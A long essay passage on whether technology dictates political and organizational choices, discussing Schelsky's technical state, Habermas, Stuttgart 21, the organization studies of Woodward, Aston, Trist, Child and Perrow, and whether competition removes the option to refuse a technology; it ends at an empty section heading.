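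The German word for this kind of pressure is *Sachzwang* (from *Sache*, a matter or thing, and *Zwang*, compulsion), a constraint that lies in the facts of a matter and appears to leave only one workable decision. Schelsky called technology human beings' own work and didn't think it had escaped from them, so they were submitting to constraints they had produced. Haring considers it misleading to describe Schelsky's theory as the rule of an autonomous technology.

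### A state in which nobody rules

Schelsky thought the state had fused with modern technology. In West Germany in 1961, the government ran the railways, the post and the telephones, and it paid for nuclear research. A minister responsible for a telephone network has to keep it working, and the more exactly experts can tell him how, the less he has left to decide. Ellul had made a similar point about ministers and technicians. Schelsky added that the experts don't decide anything either, because they only do what the matter requires. In his words, "nobody 'rules' any more", and there is only an apparatus that people must operate properly.

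This separates him from earlier supporters of government by experts. In 1921 Thorstein Veblen proposed a "soviet of technicians" that would take over American industry from its owners and give orders. Schelsky's experts have no will to impose, so he avoided the word "technocracy".

Schelsky concluded that the technical state takes away the substance of democracy without being antidemocratic. In such a state, the government administers what is necessary, and parliament checks that it does so properly. Citizens lack the knowledge to take part, so parties campaign only to win their consent to measures that would be taken anyway. The old institutions can remain as empty shells without any change to the constitution.

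Schelsky also held that modern technology needs no legitimacy, since people rule with it because it works. The Berlin Wall, which went up five months after his lecture, did what its builders wanted for 28 years, but it didn't make the East German government legitimate to the people it kept in.

Schelsky's argument from rivalry between states depends on his definition of sovereignty. Max Weber had defined the state by its monopoly of legitimate force. Schelsky proposed that the sovereign is whoever commands the most effective scientific and technical means in a society. He also held that the new civilization was changing relations between states. By his definition, a government that leaves an effective technique to a foreign power loses some of its sovereignty, so it has a reason to adopt every such technique it can.

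Sweden is a useful test because it belonged to no alliance. In the 1960s its scientists were close to being able to build an atomic bomb, but the government gave up the option, signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and kept the country's independence. Sweden may have counted on American help in a war, though, so the case shows only that a small country with powerful friends could refuse the bomb.

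Schelsky called his account a model, and described West Germany as still a state of interest groups, on its way to becoming a technical state. In most fields, he wrote, scientists hadn't yet found the one best way, so experts wrote competing reports and politicians could choose between them. This is a large concession, because politicians lose their choice only if the experts eventually agree. Haring doubts that they will, since research proceeds by trial and error and scientists keep revising their results. She also notes that Schelsky blamed interest groups for obstructing the common good, and so shared the preference for efficiency that he claimed only to describe.

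### Why conservatives could welcome it

Schelsky knew Ellul's *La Technique* in French and drew on it. The book includes the ideas of the one best way, the spread of technique into every field, and the minister with only one reasonable option. But Ellul feared for individual freedom, while Schelsky's circle worried more about order.

Hacke (2011), in *Stuttgart 21*, an essay on the afterlife of the technical state, groups Schelsky with Gehlen, the sociologist Hans Freyer and the constitutional lawyer Ernst Forsthoff. All four had belonged to the radical right before the war and become involved with Nazism. Afterwards they gave up the idea of a national revolution but still distrusted liberal democracy. Conservatives had traditionally relied on religion, custom and rank to hold society together. These men turned to technology, because people can't vote against a constraint that lies in the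 facts. Hacke suspects that they were also making up for their own earlier errors by adopting a theory in which ideas no longer mattered.

Forsthoff (1971), in *Der Staat der Industriegesellschaft*, shows what such conservatives feared. He begins with the religious civil wars of early modern Europe, which the sovereign state ended, and goes on to the Weimar Republic, which was in danger of becoming dependent on organized economic interests. He thought politics became a matter of expert knowledge as governments took on more responsibility for the economy. But business associations held much of that knowledge, so the government had to bargain with them.

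His account creates a difficulty for Schelsky. An expert paid by an industry may know the facts better than anyone in the ministry, but he also has an interest in which facts the minister hears.

### Work and interaction

In *Technik und Wissenschaft als "Ideologie"?* (1968), an essay for Marcuse's birthday, Habermas used one distinction to reject both Schelsky's conclusion and Marcuse's hope for a different technology.

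Habermas defines *work*, or purposive-rational action, as action that pursues defined goals under given conditions. It follows technical rules based on experience, or strategies that people derive from their preferences and general maxims. He defines *interaction* as action that follows shared norms. These norms define what people expect of one another, and at least two people must understand and accept them.

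Habermas distinguishes work from interaction, and breaking a rule has different consequences in each. A baker who forgets the yeast gets flat bread whatever anyone thinks about it, while a baker who sells underweight loaves suffers for it only if other people object and punish him. People get better at work by gaining more control over things, and better at interaction by settling their norms in discussion that nobody dominates. A society can therefore make great progress in one and none in the other.

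Habermas argued against Marcuse that modern science and technology could be one historical project among several only if people could conceive of an alternative, which he didn't think they could. He drew on Gehlen, who had described the history of technology as a step-by-step transfer of human functions to machines. People first strengthened or replaced their hands and legs, then their muscles as a source of energy, then their senses, and finally the brain. If technology follows the structure of work in this way, it belongs to the whole species and not to capitalism, and people who have to work to live can't exchange it for a technology of another kind.

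Marcuse had hoped that people might treat nature as a partner. Habermas found this somewhat appealing and allowed that people might try to communicate with animals, plants and even stones. But that would be interaction, and it couldn't replace technology, which farmers would still need to produce wheat.

The argument is convincing about technology in general, but it shows less about particular machines than it seems to. Every weaving machine replaces some work of the hands, but this doesn't determine how fast it runs or whether the weaver can stop it. Feenberg's steamboat boiler is an example of what the argument leaves open. Habermas could have accepted the example, since he wrote that social interests still determine the direction, functions and speed of technical progress.

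### Technocratic consciousness

Unlike Schelsky, Habermas asked why people might come to believe that nobody rules. He thought liberal capitalism had once drawn its legitimacy from the idea that the market was fair because everyone exchanged equal values. Economic crises discredited that idea, and governments stepped in to keep the economy stable. They promised welfare, secure jobs and a chance to get ahead. Keeping those promises required economic growth, which came to depend on science and technology.

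A government in this position spends most of its effort on preventing trouble such as recessions, which looks like a technical task. It seldom asks what Habermas calls practical questions, which concern how people want to live together, such as whether they would prefer more free time to more goods. Public discussion of these questions could even be a nuisance, because it might cast doubt on the whole arrangement.

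Habermas describes technocratic consciousness as the belief that makes people accept their exclusion from political decisions. According to this belief, technical progress follows its own laws and creates constraints that any sensible government must obey, so voters have nothing to decide except which leaders will run the administration. The belief hides the interests involved, because private ownership and the existing distribution of rewards drop out of the discussion. People stop noticing the difference between what Habermas calls work and interaction, and they treat a dispute over norms as if it were a technical error.

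Habermas did not accept Schelsky's description as true. He wrote that the technocratic programme had not been realized anywhere, even in its beginnings, although it reflected some real tendencies. He thought Schelsky's theory mattered mainly because ordinary people might come to believe it.

It is harder to say how many of them did. Habermas offered no survey evidence and admitted that an essay couldn't seriously test his scheme. The main issue in the West German election of 1972 was Willy Brandt's treaties with the communist East, a practical question in Habermas's sense, and about 91 percent of the electorate voted.

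### A railway station without alternatives

In 1994 politicians and railway managers presented Stuttgart 21, a plan to replace the city's terminus with an underground through station. In October 2006 the state parliament approved it by 115 votes to 15. Hacke writes that the planners excluded critical expert opinions and refused to consider other plans, and that many participants apparently believed they were carrying out an anonymous *Sachzwang* (practical necessity). In 2010 tens of thousands of people demonstrated against the project.

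The case for the station rested partly on facts. Trains have to reverse in a terminus. Eight underground tracks could replace about twice as many on the surface and free around 100 hectares in the middle of the city. The builders would have to cut down old trees in the palace gardens.

The planners also had aims: faster journeys, a rail link to the airport and new housing on the old tracks. Nobody can deduce these aims from the facts. Someone who mainly wanted more regional trains could accept the same facts, and the opponents had a plan to modernize the terminus.

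The remaining premises were value judgements about how many billions a shorter journey was worth, whether new apartments were preferable to old trees, and who should pay if the tunnels cost more than expected. The official estimate was about €4.5 billion in 2009 and has since passed €11 billion.

The conclusion that the station had to go underground follows only after somebody has fixed the aims and the acceptable cost. Given those choices, it may well follow, since a fast through line can't easily cross a city centre on the surface. But the planners made those choices before they invited the public to look at the engineering.

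Schelsky could reply that Stuttgart was only a dispute between experts, of the kind he expected until science improved, and that better calculation would have ended it. Events came close to testing this reply. After a mediator stepped in, the railway had to simulate its timetable, and in 2011 Swiss consultants confirmed that the new station could handle 49 trains in the busiest hour, about a third more than the old one. The protests went on, because many opponents cared more about the money and the park than about capacity.

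A referendum decided the matter in November 2011. The Greens, who opposed the station, had called it after coming to power in the state that spring. Nearly 59 percent voted against withdrawing the state's money, and the Green premier accepted the result.

Schelsky's argument is stronger on how past commitments limit later choices. By 2011 the partners had signed contracts, and the railway estimated that stopping would cost about €1.5 billion, though opponents thought it would cost much less. These costs were real, and they narrowed the choice of people who had never agreed to the project. But they came from earlier decisions, so the constraints voters face may result from choices politicians made years before.

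Germany restricted research on embryonic stem cells for ethical reasons, which seems to show that a society can decline a technique. Haring also thinks Schelsky would call the restriction temporary and point to its later loosening. In 2002 parliament allowed scientists to import only cell lines that existed before that year, and in 2008 it moved the date to May 2007. This gives Schelsky some support, but parliament kept the restriction. If any future change would count in his favour, no law could count against him.

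### The German debate and its later judges

The technocracy debate occupied much of West German social science in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Young scholars on the left, among them Claus Offe and Dieter Senghaas, attacked Schelsky, but their main concern was whether they could democratize a country they found resistant to change. In 1973 the philosopher Hans Lenk counted twelve meanings of the technocracy thesis. Hermann Lübbe remarked that nobody who heard the word "technocracy" could know in advance which problem the speaker had in mind.

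Lübbe criticized the theory from a more conservative position. According to Hacke, he regarded the order ruled by *Sachzwang* as only a thought model. Lübbe argued that experts prepare and compare plans, but politicians and voters still decide, and the experts have to win their consent. He was describing how a constitution is supposed to work, and politicians in Stuttgart did not always meet that standard. Hacke also says that Habermas took the technocratic model for a description of West German reality, which is too strong a reading of the 1968 essay.

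The political scientist Michael Greven (1987), in *"Technischer Staat" als Ideologie und Utopie*, calls the thesis of the technical state false as a description, an ideology that protects those in power, and a utopia that revives the old dream of a society without rulers. He argues that politics distributes scarce goods and decides which values become binding, and that technology doesn't end the conflicts over either. Engineers can compare two pumps by the energy they use, but no such measure exists for comparing values. He adds that the "one best way" is often just the most profitable one.

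Greven also explains why people find the thesis plausible. He argues that most citizens never see the offices where officials and managers bargain, so the results look unalterable to them, but anyone who gets involved encounters the power of other people. He listed disputes that were then open, including whether the fast breeder reactor at Kalkar would start up and whether the nuclear reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf would be finished. Kalkar supports his argument well, because the reactor was completed at a cost of about seven billion marks but never ran. Wackersdorf is weaker evidence, since the companies behind the plant abandoned it in 1989 after years of protest, but largely because reprocessing in France was cheaper.

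Greven goes too far when he says that political questions have no right or wrong answers, only answers that benefit some people more than others. Whether a reactor's cooling system will survive a burst pipe has a right answer, and a minister ought to know it before deciding. Greven is more persuasive when he criticizes his own side. Opponents of nuclear power had begun to argue that its risks were too great for ordinary majority decisions. In his view, they were repeating Schelsky's mistake by trying to take their own conviction out of politics.

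*Schelskys Theorie des technischen Staates* (1987), a paper from the same sociologists' conference, judges Schelsky less harshly. It finds no direct account in his work of the new forms of social control, but credits him with drawing attention to how technology changes people's motives and how their fascination with it helps it gain acceptance. Haring's position is somewhere in between. She sees no sign that politics is withering away, and notes that politicians often pick experts who will support what they already want.

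Politicians continued to argue that they had no choice after Schelsky's theory of the technical state had faded. Margaret Thatcher told the British that there was no alternative to her economic policy. In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel called aid for Greece *alternativlos*, "without alternative", and a jury of linguists chose the term as the worst word of the year. In 2013 opponents of her euro policy founded a party called Alternative for Germany.

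Germany's limit on public borrowing, which parliament wrote into the constitution in 2009, long served as a *Sachzwang* in this sense. Ministers cited it to explain why they couldn't repair bridges. In March 2025, with Russia at war in Ukraine and American protection in doubt, parliament exempted most defence spending from the limit, less than a month after an election in which Friedrich Merz, the incoming chancellor, had campaigned on keeping the limit. Fear of a rival made the change urgent, much as Schelsky's definition of sovereignty would suggest, but it still required a two-thirds majority. Merz needed the Greens' votes, and they got €100 billion for climate projects in return.

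## Does technology dictate the form of organizations? Evidence from Woodward to Perrow

Schelsky expected technical requirements to leave ministers with only one workable decision. This is hard to test on governments, because a country has only one government at a time. It is easier to test on factories, because many of them make similar things by similar methods, and a researcher can check whether their managers organize them alike. Organization theorists began doing this in the 1950s, and their results are the best evidence on the technological imperative in organizations.

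### A hundred firms in Essex

Joan Woodward began by asking whether firms that followed the management rules of the day did better. She worked at the South East Essex Technical College, where a research unit partly funded by the Marshall Plan had opened in 1953, according to Sewell and Phillips's (2010) *Introduction* to a book of essays in her honour. Management writers taught these rules and thought they applied to any firm. *The short and glorious history of organizational theory* (Perrow, 1973) lists some of them, such as planning ahead, writing down policies, and having no more than about six people report to one manager.

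Woodward and her assistants surveyed 100 of the 110 manufacturing firms in south Essex with more than 100 employees. They counted the levels of management and the people under each manager, and rated each firm's commercial success on measures such as profits and market share. Following the accepted rules of management had almost nothing to do with success. *From medieval history to smashing the medieval account of organizations* (2010), a personal recollection of Woodward, suggests that coming to the survey without the reigning theories may have helped her.

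Woodward found a pattern when she grouped the firms by how they made things. Unit producers make single items or small batches to order. Mass producers make large batches, often on an assembly line. Process producers, such as oil refineries, run materials continuously through the plant. She ranked the three types by technical complexity, meaning how far managers could control production and predict its results. She classed 24 firms as unit, 31 as mass and 25 as process producers, and the other 20 combined methods or didn't fit.

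| In the typical firm | Unit | Mass | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of management | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Workers under each first-line supervisor | 23 | 48 | 15 |
| People reporting to the chief executive | 4 | 7 | 10 |

The number of management levels increased steadily with complexity, but supervisors had the most workers in mass production. Unit and process producers also resembled each other in their loosely defined duties and mostly spoken communication, while mass producers relied on written instructions and fixed job descriptions.

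Within each group, the successful firms were close to the typical figures and the unsuccessful ones tended to be further away. Following the management writers' rules was associated with success in mass production, probably because the writers had mostly learned their trade there. According to *Woodward, Joan (1916–1971)* (2016) in The Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management, her idea that structure is contingent on technology became a foundation of contingency theory, which holds that the best way to organize depends on a firm's circumstances. By 1977 the theory had so many versions that Luthans and Stewart proposed a framework to unify them in *A General Contingency Theory of Management*. Woodward had rejected a single best way to organize all firms, but her findings still suggested that there was a best way for each technology.

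### How competition would select a structure

Woodward's firms couldn't have aimed at the typical figures, because nobody had calculated them. If technology does determine structure, something must push managers towards the right structure without their knowing what it is, and the obvious candidate is competition.

Suppose a car-parts factory has 480 operators doing simple, repetitive work. With 48 operators to a supervisor it needs 10 supervisors, but with the process plants' ratio of 15 it needs 32. If a supervisor earns 50 percent more than an operator, the 22 extra supervisors add about 7 percent to the wage bill, and a rival without them can charge less. A refinery that gave each supervisor 48 operators would save on wages, but it might lose far more if nobody noticed a rise in pressure. In either case the firm loses money until its managers copy a more successful firm, its owners replace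 the managers, or it closes.

Selection among firms works only if rivals compete, and many British manufacturers in the 1950s preferred not to. After a 1956 law required firms to register agreements that restricted competition, officials received more than 2,000 of them. Woodward's own survey includes firms with unsuitable structures that were doing badly but were still in business, so selection was at best slow. She also recorded success and structure at about the same time, so it is hard to tell whether a structure had made a firm prosper or a prosperous firm had been able to pay for the structure.

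### Size as a rival explanation

Pugh, Hickson and their colleagues in Birmingham, known as the Aston group after their university, soon checked Woodward's results with much more detailed measurements. They constructed scales for comparing organizations of any kind and reduced them statistically to four dimensions of structure. One of these, "structuring of activities", covers how far specialized jobs, standard procedures and paperwork govern what employees do.

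In 1969 David Hickson, Derek Pugh and Diana Pheysey tested what they called the technological imperative on 46 organizations in the English midlands, 31 of them manufacturers. They measured technology by factors such as how automated the equipment was and how rigidly one operation followed another. In their data, this measure had a correlation of 0.34 with structuring of activities, while the number of employees had a correlation of 0.69. Based on the squared correlations, technology accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in structuring and size for about 48 percent.

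Technology was, however, associated with the share of employees in some jobs close to production, such as inspection and maintenance, and with the number of workers per first-line supervisor. Hickson and his colleagues concluded that technology affects the parts of an organization next to the flow of work. Those parts make up nearly all of a small firm, but in a large one the personnel and accounts departments are too far from production to be affected much. This reconciles the two surveys fairly well, since Woodward included firms with little more than 100 employees, while the Aston group sampled organizations with at least 250.

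Size isn't clearly independent of technology, however. In 1972 the American sociologist Howard Aldrich reworked the Aston figures and argued that technology could come first, with size as one of its results. A firm that decides to build cars on an assembly line, for instance, has to hire thousands of people. Correlations taken at one moment fit Aldrich's causal order about as well as the Aston group's.

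In 1976, the American sociologist Peter Blau and his colleagues studied 110 factories in New Jersey. They compared Woodward's classification with two other measures of technology, the mechanization of equipment and the use of computers in the office. They too found that structure was related more to size than to technology. Some features of structure followed a curve across Woodward's categories, with unit and process plants resembling each other more than either resembled mass producers, but the study did not show that each technology imposed its own structure.

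### Why the studies disagree

The findings are hard to compare, partly because the researchers studied different things. Woodward classified whole firms by their main system of production, the Aston group scored equipment and workflow, and others asked employees how routine their work was. A car plant scores high on both automation and routine, but a hospital laboratory may have very automated equipment and a lot of unpredictable work.

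Large organizations also use several technologies at once. *Technology*, a textbook chapter, describes a factory that makes artificial fibres. Its spinning is routine, its development staff run experiments with uncertain results, and its sales staff plan for a market they can't predict. The chapter also notes that even British Rail used unit production, to overhaul preserved steam locomotives. A single technology score for such an organization averages activities that have little in common, so it probably predicts little about the whole.

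The measures of structure have weaknesses too. *Dimensional research on organization structure*, a later analysis of pooled results, points out that apart from one reading of Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, no widely accepted theory explains why the characteristics researchers measure should go together. Without such a theory, a weak correlation between technology and structure may mean either that technology has little effect or that the scale mixes characteristics technology affects with ones it doesn't.

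These explanations are plausible but hard to confirm. Miller, Glick and colleagues (1991), in *Understanding Technology-Structure Relationships*, objected that researchers usually considered one measure of technology, one of structure and one other factor at a time. They pooled the results of earlier studies to test models with more variables, and their findings went against the most common explanations of the mixed results. The disagreement probably has several causes.

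Woodward later became more cautious. Technology seemed to predict structure reasonably well in unit and process production, but in batch production, which lies between them, firms with similar machines differed a lot in structure. In a later project, she and her colleagues tested whether structure in batch production depended on the control system, which is how managers set targets for cost, quantity and quality and checked whether people met them. Managers choose this system at least in part, so under the later hypothesis they have more influence over structure.

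### One seam, two ways of working

In the 1950s, researchers from the Tavistock Institute in London studied British coal mines. The project lasted eight years with interruptions, according to Wellcome Collection's archive record *National Coal Board (NCB)*. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues report on two coalfaces where technology hardly varied. Both were in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and similar haulage.

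Both were longwalls, where men work along a coal face in a daily cycle of three shifts. The first shift undercuts the coal with machines and blasts it loose. On the second, fillers shovel it onto a conveyor and set roof supports. The third moves the conveyor forward and extends the tunnels. If one shift falls behind, the next can't start properly.

On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. The fillers were paid by the ton, so they didn't worry much about where they put the roof supports, which the next shift had to move. Managers paid extra for the work this caused, so the men who did it didn't object much. Nearly a third of all time at the face was spent on work outside the planned cycle.

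On the composite face, 41 men formed one team and shared their pay equally. They rotated tasks and shifts by rules they made themselves, and anyone who finished early went on to the next job. They spent less than 1 percent of their time on unplanned work. They were absent for 8.2 percent of their possible shifts, compared with 20 percent on the conventional face. They worked for 65 weeks without missing a day's cut, compared with 12 weeks for the conventional team.

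The composite team produced 5.3 tons per man per shift and the conventional team 3.5. Some of that gap came from the seam, which was 26 inches thick on the composite face and 21 inches on the conventional one. Trist and colleagues estimated that at full efficiency the composite face could have produced 5.6 tons and the conventional face 4.5, so the teams reached about 95 and 78 percent of what was possible. At 78 percent, the composite team would have produced about 4.4 tons, so roughly half of the gap was due to better coal and half to better working. Trist and colleagues also give a lower figure of 67 percent for the conventional face, which makes no allowance for its poorer haulage.

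The comparison covers only one pair of coalfaces, and the men may have differed in ways that nobody measured, but it is good evidence that a technology can leave room for two quite different organizations. But Trist and colleagues had predicted that composite working would suit the mine better, and in *Socio-technical approach* they treated each production unit as a system with a technical and a social side that have to fit together. So they agreed with Woodward that some structures suit a technology better than others.

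The coalface evidence counts more strongly against the idea that competition selects the better structure. Conventional working was more common, although it produced less. The National Coal Board had owned nearly all British mines since 1947, so a badly organized face lost no customers to a rival mine.

The composite method became a model for reformers elsewhere. Enid Mumford's *The story of socio-technical design* (2006) traces the method's influence on the design of computer systems and contrasts the agreements that workers and managers reached in the 1960s and 1970s with the much harsher economic climate of the 1980s and 1990s. If self-managing teams had always been more productive, hard times should have made them more popular. Perhaps the gains were less reliable outside Durham, or some managers were unwilling to give up control even for more output.

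### Strategic choice

John Child, a British organization theorist who had worked with the Aston group, turned such doubts into a general argument in 1972. He thought researchers who correlated technology or size with structure had left out the people who decide on the structure. In every organization, a few people have the power to make such decisions. Child called these people the dominant coalition and their decision-making "strategic choice".

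Child thought managers could choose more than their organization's structure. They also decide which markets to enter and which technology to buy, so a constraint that looks external may follow from their own earlier decision. For example, a publisher that prints on its own presses has to organize shifts of printers, but it could send the work to a printing firm. Large firms can also influence their surroundings, as Winner described railways and utilities doing.

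Child's most important point is that a structure that fits badly costs money, but the cost may be small compared with the effects of a good product or a lack of rivals. Suppose a firm earns a return of 12 percent a year and its owners are content with 8. The directors can keep a structure that costs 2 points of that return because they like it, or because changing it would mean dismissing old colleagues. Nobody will insist on a change until the return falls below 8 percent.

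Child's argument doesn't refute Woodward, since some structures may still do better than others. On his account, managers with money to spare can ignore the difference, sometimes for a long time. His argument also roughly predicts that firms with the same technology should look more alike in industries with thin profits than in industries with fat ones. But critics could fairly complain that "choice" is too convenient an explanation for all the variation that technology and size don't explain, because some of it will be accident, imitation or bad measurement.

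### Perrow's four kinds of work

Charles Perrow's view was at first closer to Woodward's than to Child's. In a 1967 article, he defined technology as the work people do on some material, with or without tools or machines. He asked how many exceptions workers encounter, and whether they can work out how to handle them by logical analysis or have to rely on experience and intuition.

The answers give four types of technology. An ordinary steel mill has few exceptions and known ways of dealing with them, so its work is routine. Engineers who build heavy machinery to order meet many exceptions but can solve them by analysis, which Perrow called engineering technology. Makers of specialty glass meet few exceptions but must handle them by skill and feel, so their work is a craft. Aerospace firms meet many exceptions and have no standard way of solving them, so their work is nonroutine. Perrow expected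 routine work to go with rules and central control, and nonroutine work to go with wide discretion and constant consultation among colleagues.

Technology in Perrow's sense includes what people believe about the material they work on. Perrow had studied institutions for young offenders. Staff who think the boys are all alike can manage them with fixed rules, while staff who think each boy has different problems need more discretion. These beliefs shape the technology, which then shapes the organization. This leaves room for choice before technology has its effect, although in 1967 Perrow mostly treated technology as the cause and structure as the result.

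### Technologies that no organization fits

Perrow's view changed after he studied the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Somebody had left the valves on the backup pumps closed. A relief valve then opened as designed to reduce the pressure in the reactor but stuck open, while a light in the control room seemed to indicate that it had closed. The operators had learned never to let too much water into one part of the system. Their instruments suggested that this was happening, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

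In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling will have accidents now and then, however good their staff. A system has complex interactions when its parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't immediately see. It is tightly coupled when events follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so people have no time to stop and think. A nuclear power station has both properties. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so one professor's absence doesn't stop other departments from working. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers can generally follow what is happening in it.

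Perrow thought that tight coupling and complex interactions require authority to be organized in opposite ways. Tight coupling requires centralization, because operators have to carry out the right response at once, without discussion, so somebody must have worked it out beforehand. Complex interactions require decentralization, because the people on the spot have to investigate events that the rules don't cover and try out their own ideas. He saw no way to do both. At Three Mile Island, the operators followed a rule that was sound in nearly all circumstances, and doing so made the accident worse.

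Winner held that the atomic bomb requires a rigid chain of command. Perrow went further and thought that no form of authority would make some technologies safe enough. He recommended abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restricting marine transport and some research on DNA, and trying to improve technologies such as chemical plants and airliners. If he was right, the requirements a technology places on its users can be a reason to refuse it.

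Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other Berkeley researchers disputed Perrow's claim that no organization could be both centralized and decentralized, as he thought complex, tightly coupled technologies required. On American aircraft carriers they found a strict hierarchy that changed with the situation. When planes are landing, authority passes to the people with the relevant knowledge, and even a junior sailor who sees something wrong can stop a landing. Airlines took a similar approach from around 1980, training captains to listen to their crews and junior pilots to speak up. Perrow had classed airliners as complex and tightly coupled, but flying has since become far safer.

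Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, tested both views on the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found more support for Perrow than he had expected. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At one in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it gave pilots the signal to take off in fighters carrying nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them on the runway by driving towards them and flashing his lights.

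Perrow's claim that nobody can organize such systems safely is probably too strong as a general rule. But airlines improved by learning from many accidents and far more near misses, and a government can't learn to handle nuclear weapons that way. His advice is therefore more convincing for the bomb than for airliners.

### Who or what does the causing

In 1988 the information systems researchers M. Lynne Markus and Daniel Robey distinguished three views of how computers change organizations. In the view they called the technological imperative, technology is an outside force that makes people organize in a certain way. In the organizational imperative, managers choose a system to meet their needs, so the organization determines the technology. In the emergent view, neither determines the result. It depends on how particular people use the system and deal with one another, so nobody can predict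 it from the technology or the organization alone.

Most of the earlier research fits this scheme. Woodward's survey comes close to a technological imperative, and Child's argument to an organizational one, though he allowed for constraints. The best evidence for the emergent view is a 1986 study by the organization theorist Stephen Barley of two American hospitals whose radiology departments started using identical scanners at about the same time. In both departments the technicians took over some decisions from the doctors, but they took over much more in one, largely because its technicians had more experience with the machine from the start and its doctors got used to relying on them. Someone who knew only the machine could have predicted the direction of the change but not its extent.

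### A recent test

Most of these studies covered no more than about a hundred organizations, and nobody could be sure that their samples were typical. Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2023), in *How things are made matters*, used online job advertisements from 2017 to 2021 to study 9,816 American manufacturing plants. They used the words in each plant's advertisements to classify its main technology as cutting material away, shaping it by force, pouring it into a mould, building it up in layers (3D printing), processing chemicals or assembling parts. They compared the plants' job titles, the skills in each job, and the number of engineers, technicians and operators the plants advertised for per technical manager.

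Plants that cut material advertised for about 14 such workers per technical manager, 3D printing plants for about 8 and chemical plants for about 7. The low figure for chemical plants fits Woodward's finding of small groups in process production. When Adrianto and colleagues allowed for automation, plant size, industry and several other factors, the gap between cutting and chemical plants shrank to about 4 workers but remained statistically significant. The ratio of office and support staff to their managers hardly differed between technologies. Hickson and his colleagues would have expected this, since these staff work far from the machines.

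Knowing a plant's technology doesn't help much in predicting how that plant is organized, though. The technologies account for less than 5 percent of the variation in the number of production workers per technical manager, and for less than 3 percent in the number of job titles or of skills per job. Adding all the other factors raises the first figure only to about 7 percent. Some of the unexplained variation is surely noise, because job advertisements record whom a plant wants to hire, not who works there. Adrianto and colleagues also had to leave out plants whose advertisements didn't reveal a technology. They conclude that the effects are real but advise managers against assuming there is an optimal division of labour or span of control.

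An earlier paper, Ben-Ner, Urtasun and Taska's *Effects of New Technologies on Work*, deals with one of these difficulties by comparing jobs within plants that advertised for both 3D printing and traditional manufacturing. The two kinds of job had the same employer and location, but the 3D printing jobs were more complex. In these plants, technology clearly affected the work people did, even under the same managers.

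Managers can still choose the technology. Adrianto and colleagues note that a firm can make a toy by pouring plastic into moulds and assembling the pieces, or by printing it whole, and each method calls for different workers. But few managers seem to reconsider this choice often. Of 1,987 plants whose main technology the researchers could identify at the start and end of a decade, 94.5 percent had kept the same one.

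## Does competition remove the choice to refuse a technology?

Woodward found badly organized firms that were still in business, and the National Coal Board went on using the less productive way of working its coalfaces. In these cases competition punished people slowly, or not at all, for passing up a better method. Competitive compulsion is a much stronger claim, that rivalry punishes whoever refuses an effective technology so heavily that refusal is not a real option. None of the critics set out the argument for it in full. In its strongest general form it has four premises:

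1. Rivals compete on something that matters for their survival.
2. The technology gives whoever adopts it a decisive advantage in that competition.
3. The rivals cannot bind each other to do without it.
4. Those who refuse it are beaten before they can respond.

Ellul claims that technique gives a decisive advantage and that whoever refuses it is defeated. By Schelsky's definition, a state that leaves an effective technique to a foreign power loses some of its sovereignty. Marcuse adds that rivals have to match one another's technical gains, as he expected the West to match Soviet automation. Mumford offers the argument almost no support, since he thought governments used their enemies to justify what they already wanted to build. Winner mostly avoids the argument, but his account of drift suggests that people fail to agree to abstain partly because they often notice the harm too late. None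 of the five argues in general that rivals can't bind each other, and without that premise it doesn't follow that competition removes the choice to refuse.

### What "no real choice" can mean

Sometimes people have no alternative to a new technology. Once ice companies stopped delivering, a family couldn't keep its icebox cold. More often people have an alternative that they can't bear to take. A handloom weaver in 1840 could keep weaving, but he earned so little that his children went hungry.

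The philosopher G. A. Cohen addressed this problem in Marx's claim that capitalism forces workers to sell their labour. In "The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom" (1983), he argued that circumstances can force a person to do something even when there are alternatives, as long as none of them is acceptable.

Cohen also imagined ten people in a locked room with a single heavy key. Any of them can pick it up and leave, but the door then closes for good. Each is free to leave as long as the others stay, but the ten are not free to leave together, which Cohen called collective unfreedom. He thought British workers were in a similar position, because a determined worker could save up and open a shop, but there was room for only a limited number of shops.

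Rivals who would all prefer to do without a technology could refuse it together, but none of them can safely refuse it alone. Students who would have paid to get everyone at their university off TikTok were in this position. The United States and the Soviet Union may have been in the same position over the hydrogen bomb, unless Sakharov was right that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick.

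A government can subsidize people who refuse a technology if expense is the only thing that makes refusal unbearable. When refusal is safe only if everyone refuses, rivals need an agreement they can trust. The argument that competition removes the choice to refuse rules out such an agreement by assuming that rivals can't bind each other. Without that assumption, the argument proves only that nobody can refuse alone.

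### How fast refusers fall behind

Whether refusers lose before they can respond depends partly on how much faster adopters grow. Suppose, as an illustration, that two countries have equal economies. One adopts a technology and grows by 5 percent a year, while the other refuses it and grows by 3 percent. The adopter's economy becomes twice as large as the refuser's after about 36 years (ln 2 ÷ ln(1.05/1.03)). If the adopter grows by 20 percent a year instead, this takes about 4.5 years.

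Suppose the refuser takes five years to notice the gap, change its mind and install the technology. In the slow case, the adopter's economy is by then about 10 percent larger, and the refuser has lost little. In the fast case, it is more than twice as large. The gap can also close, since a latecomer can copy what others had to invent. Japan's economy grew by nearly 10 percent a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, largely with foreign methods.

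No large country has grown by 20 percent a year for long, but firms often have, so this premise is more likely to hold for firms than for states.

A country can also be much smaller than its neighbour without being beaten. Canada's economy is less than a tenth the size of America's, but that alone does not put Canada in danger. But an enemy no larger than its opponent can win quickly if a single campaign decides the war. In 1940 the Germans had fewer tanks than the French and British but used them better, and France had no time to copy their methods. The growth figures therefore apply only to rivals who compete gradually.

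### An airliner and a weapon

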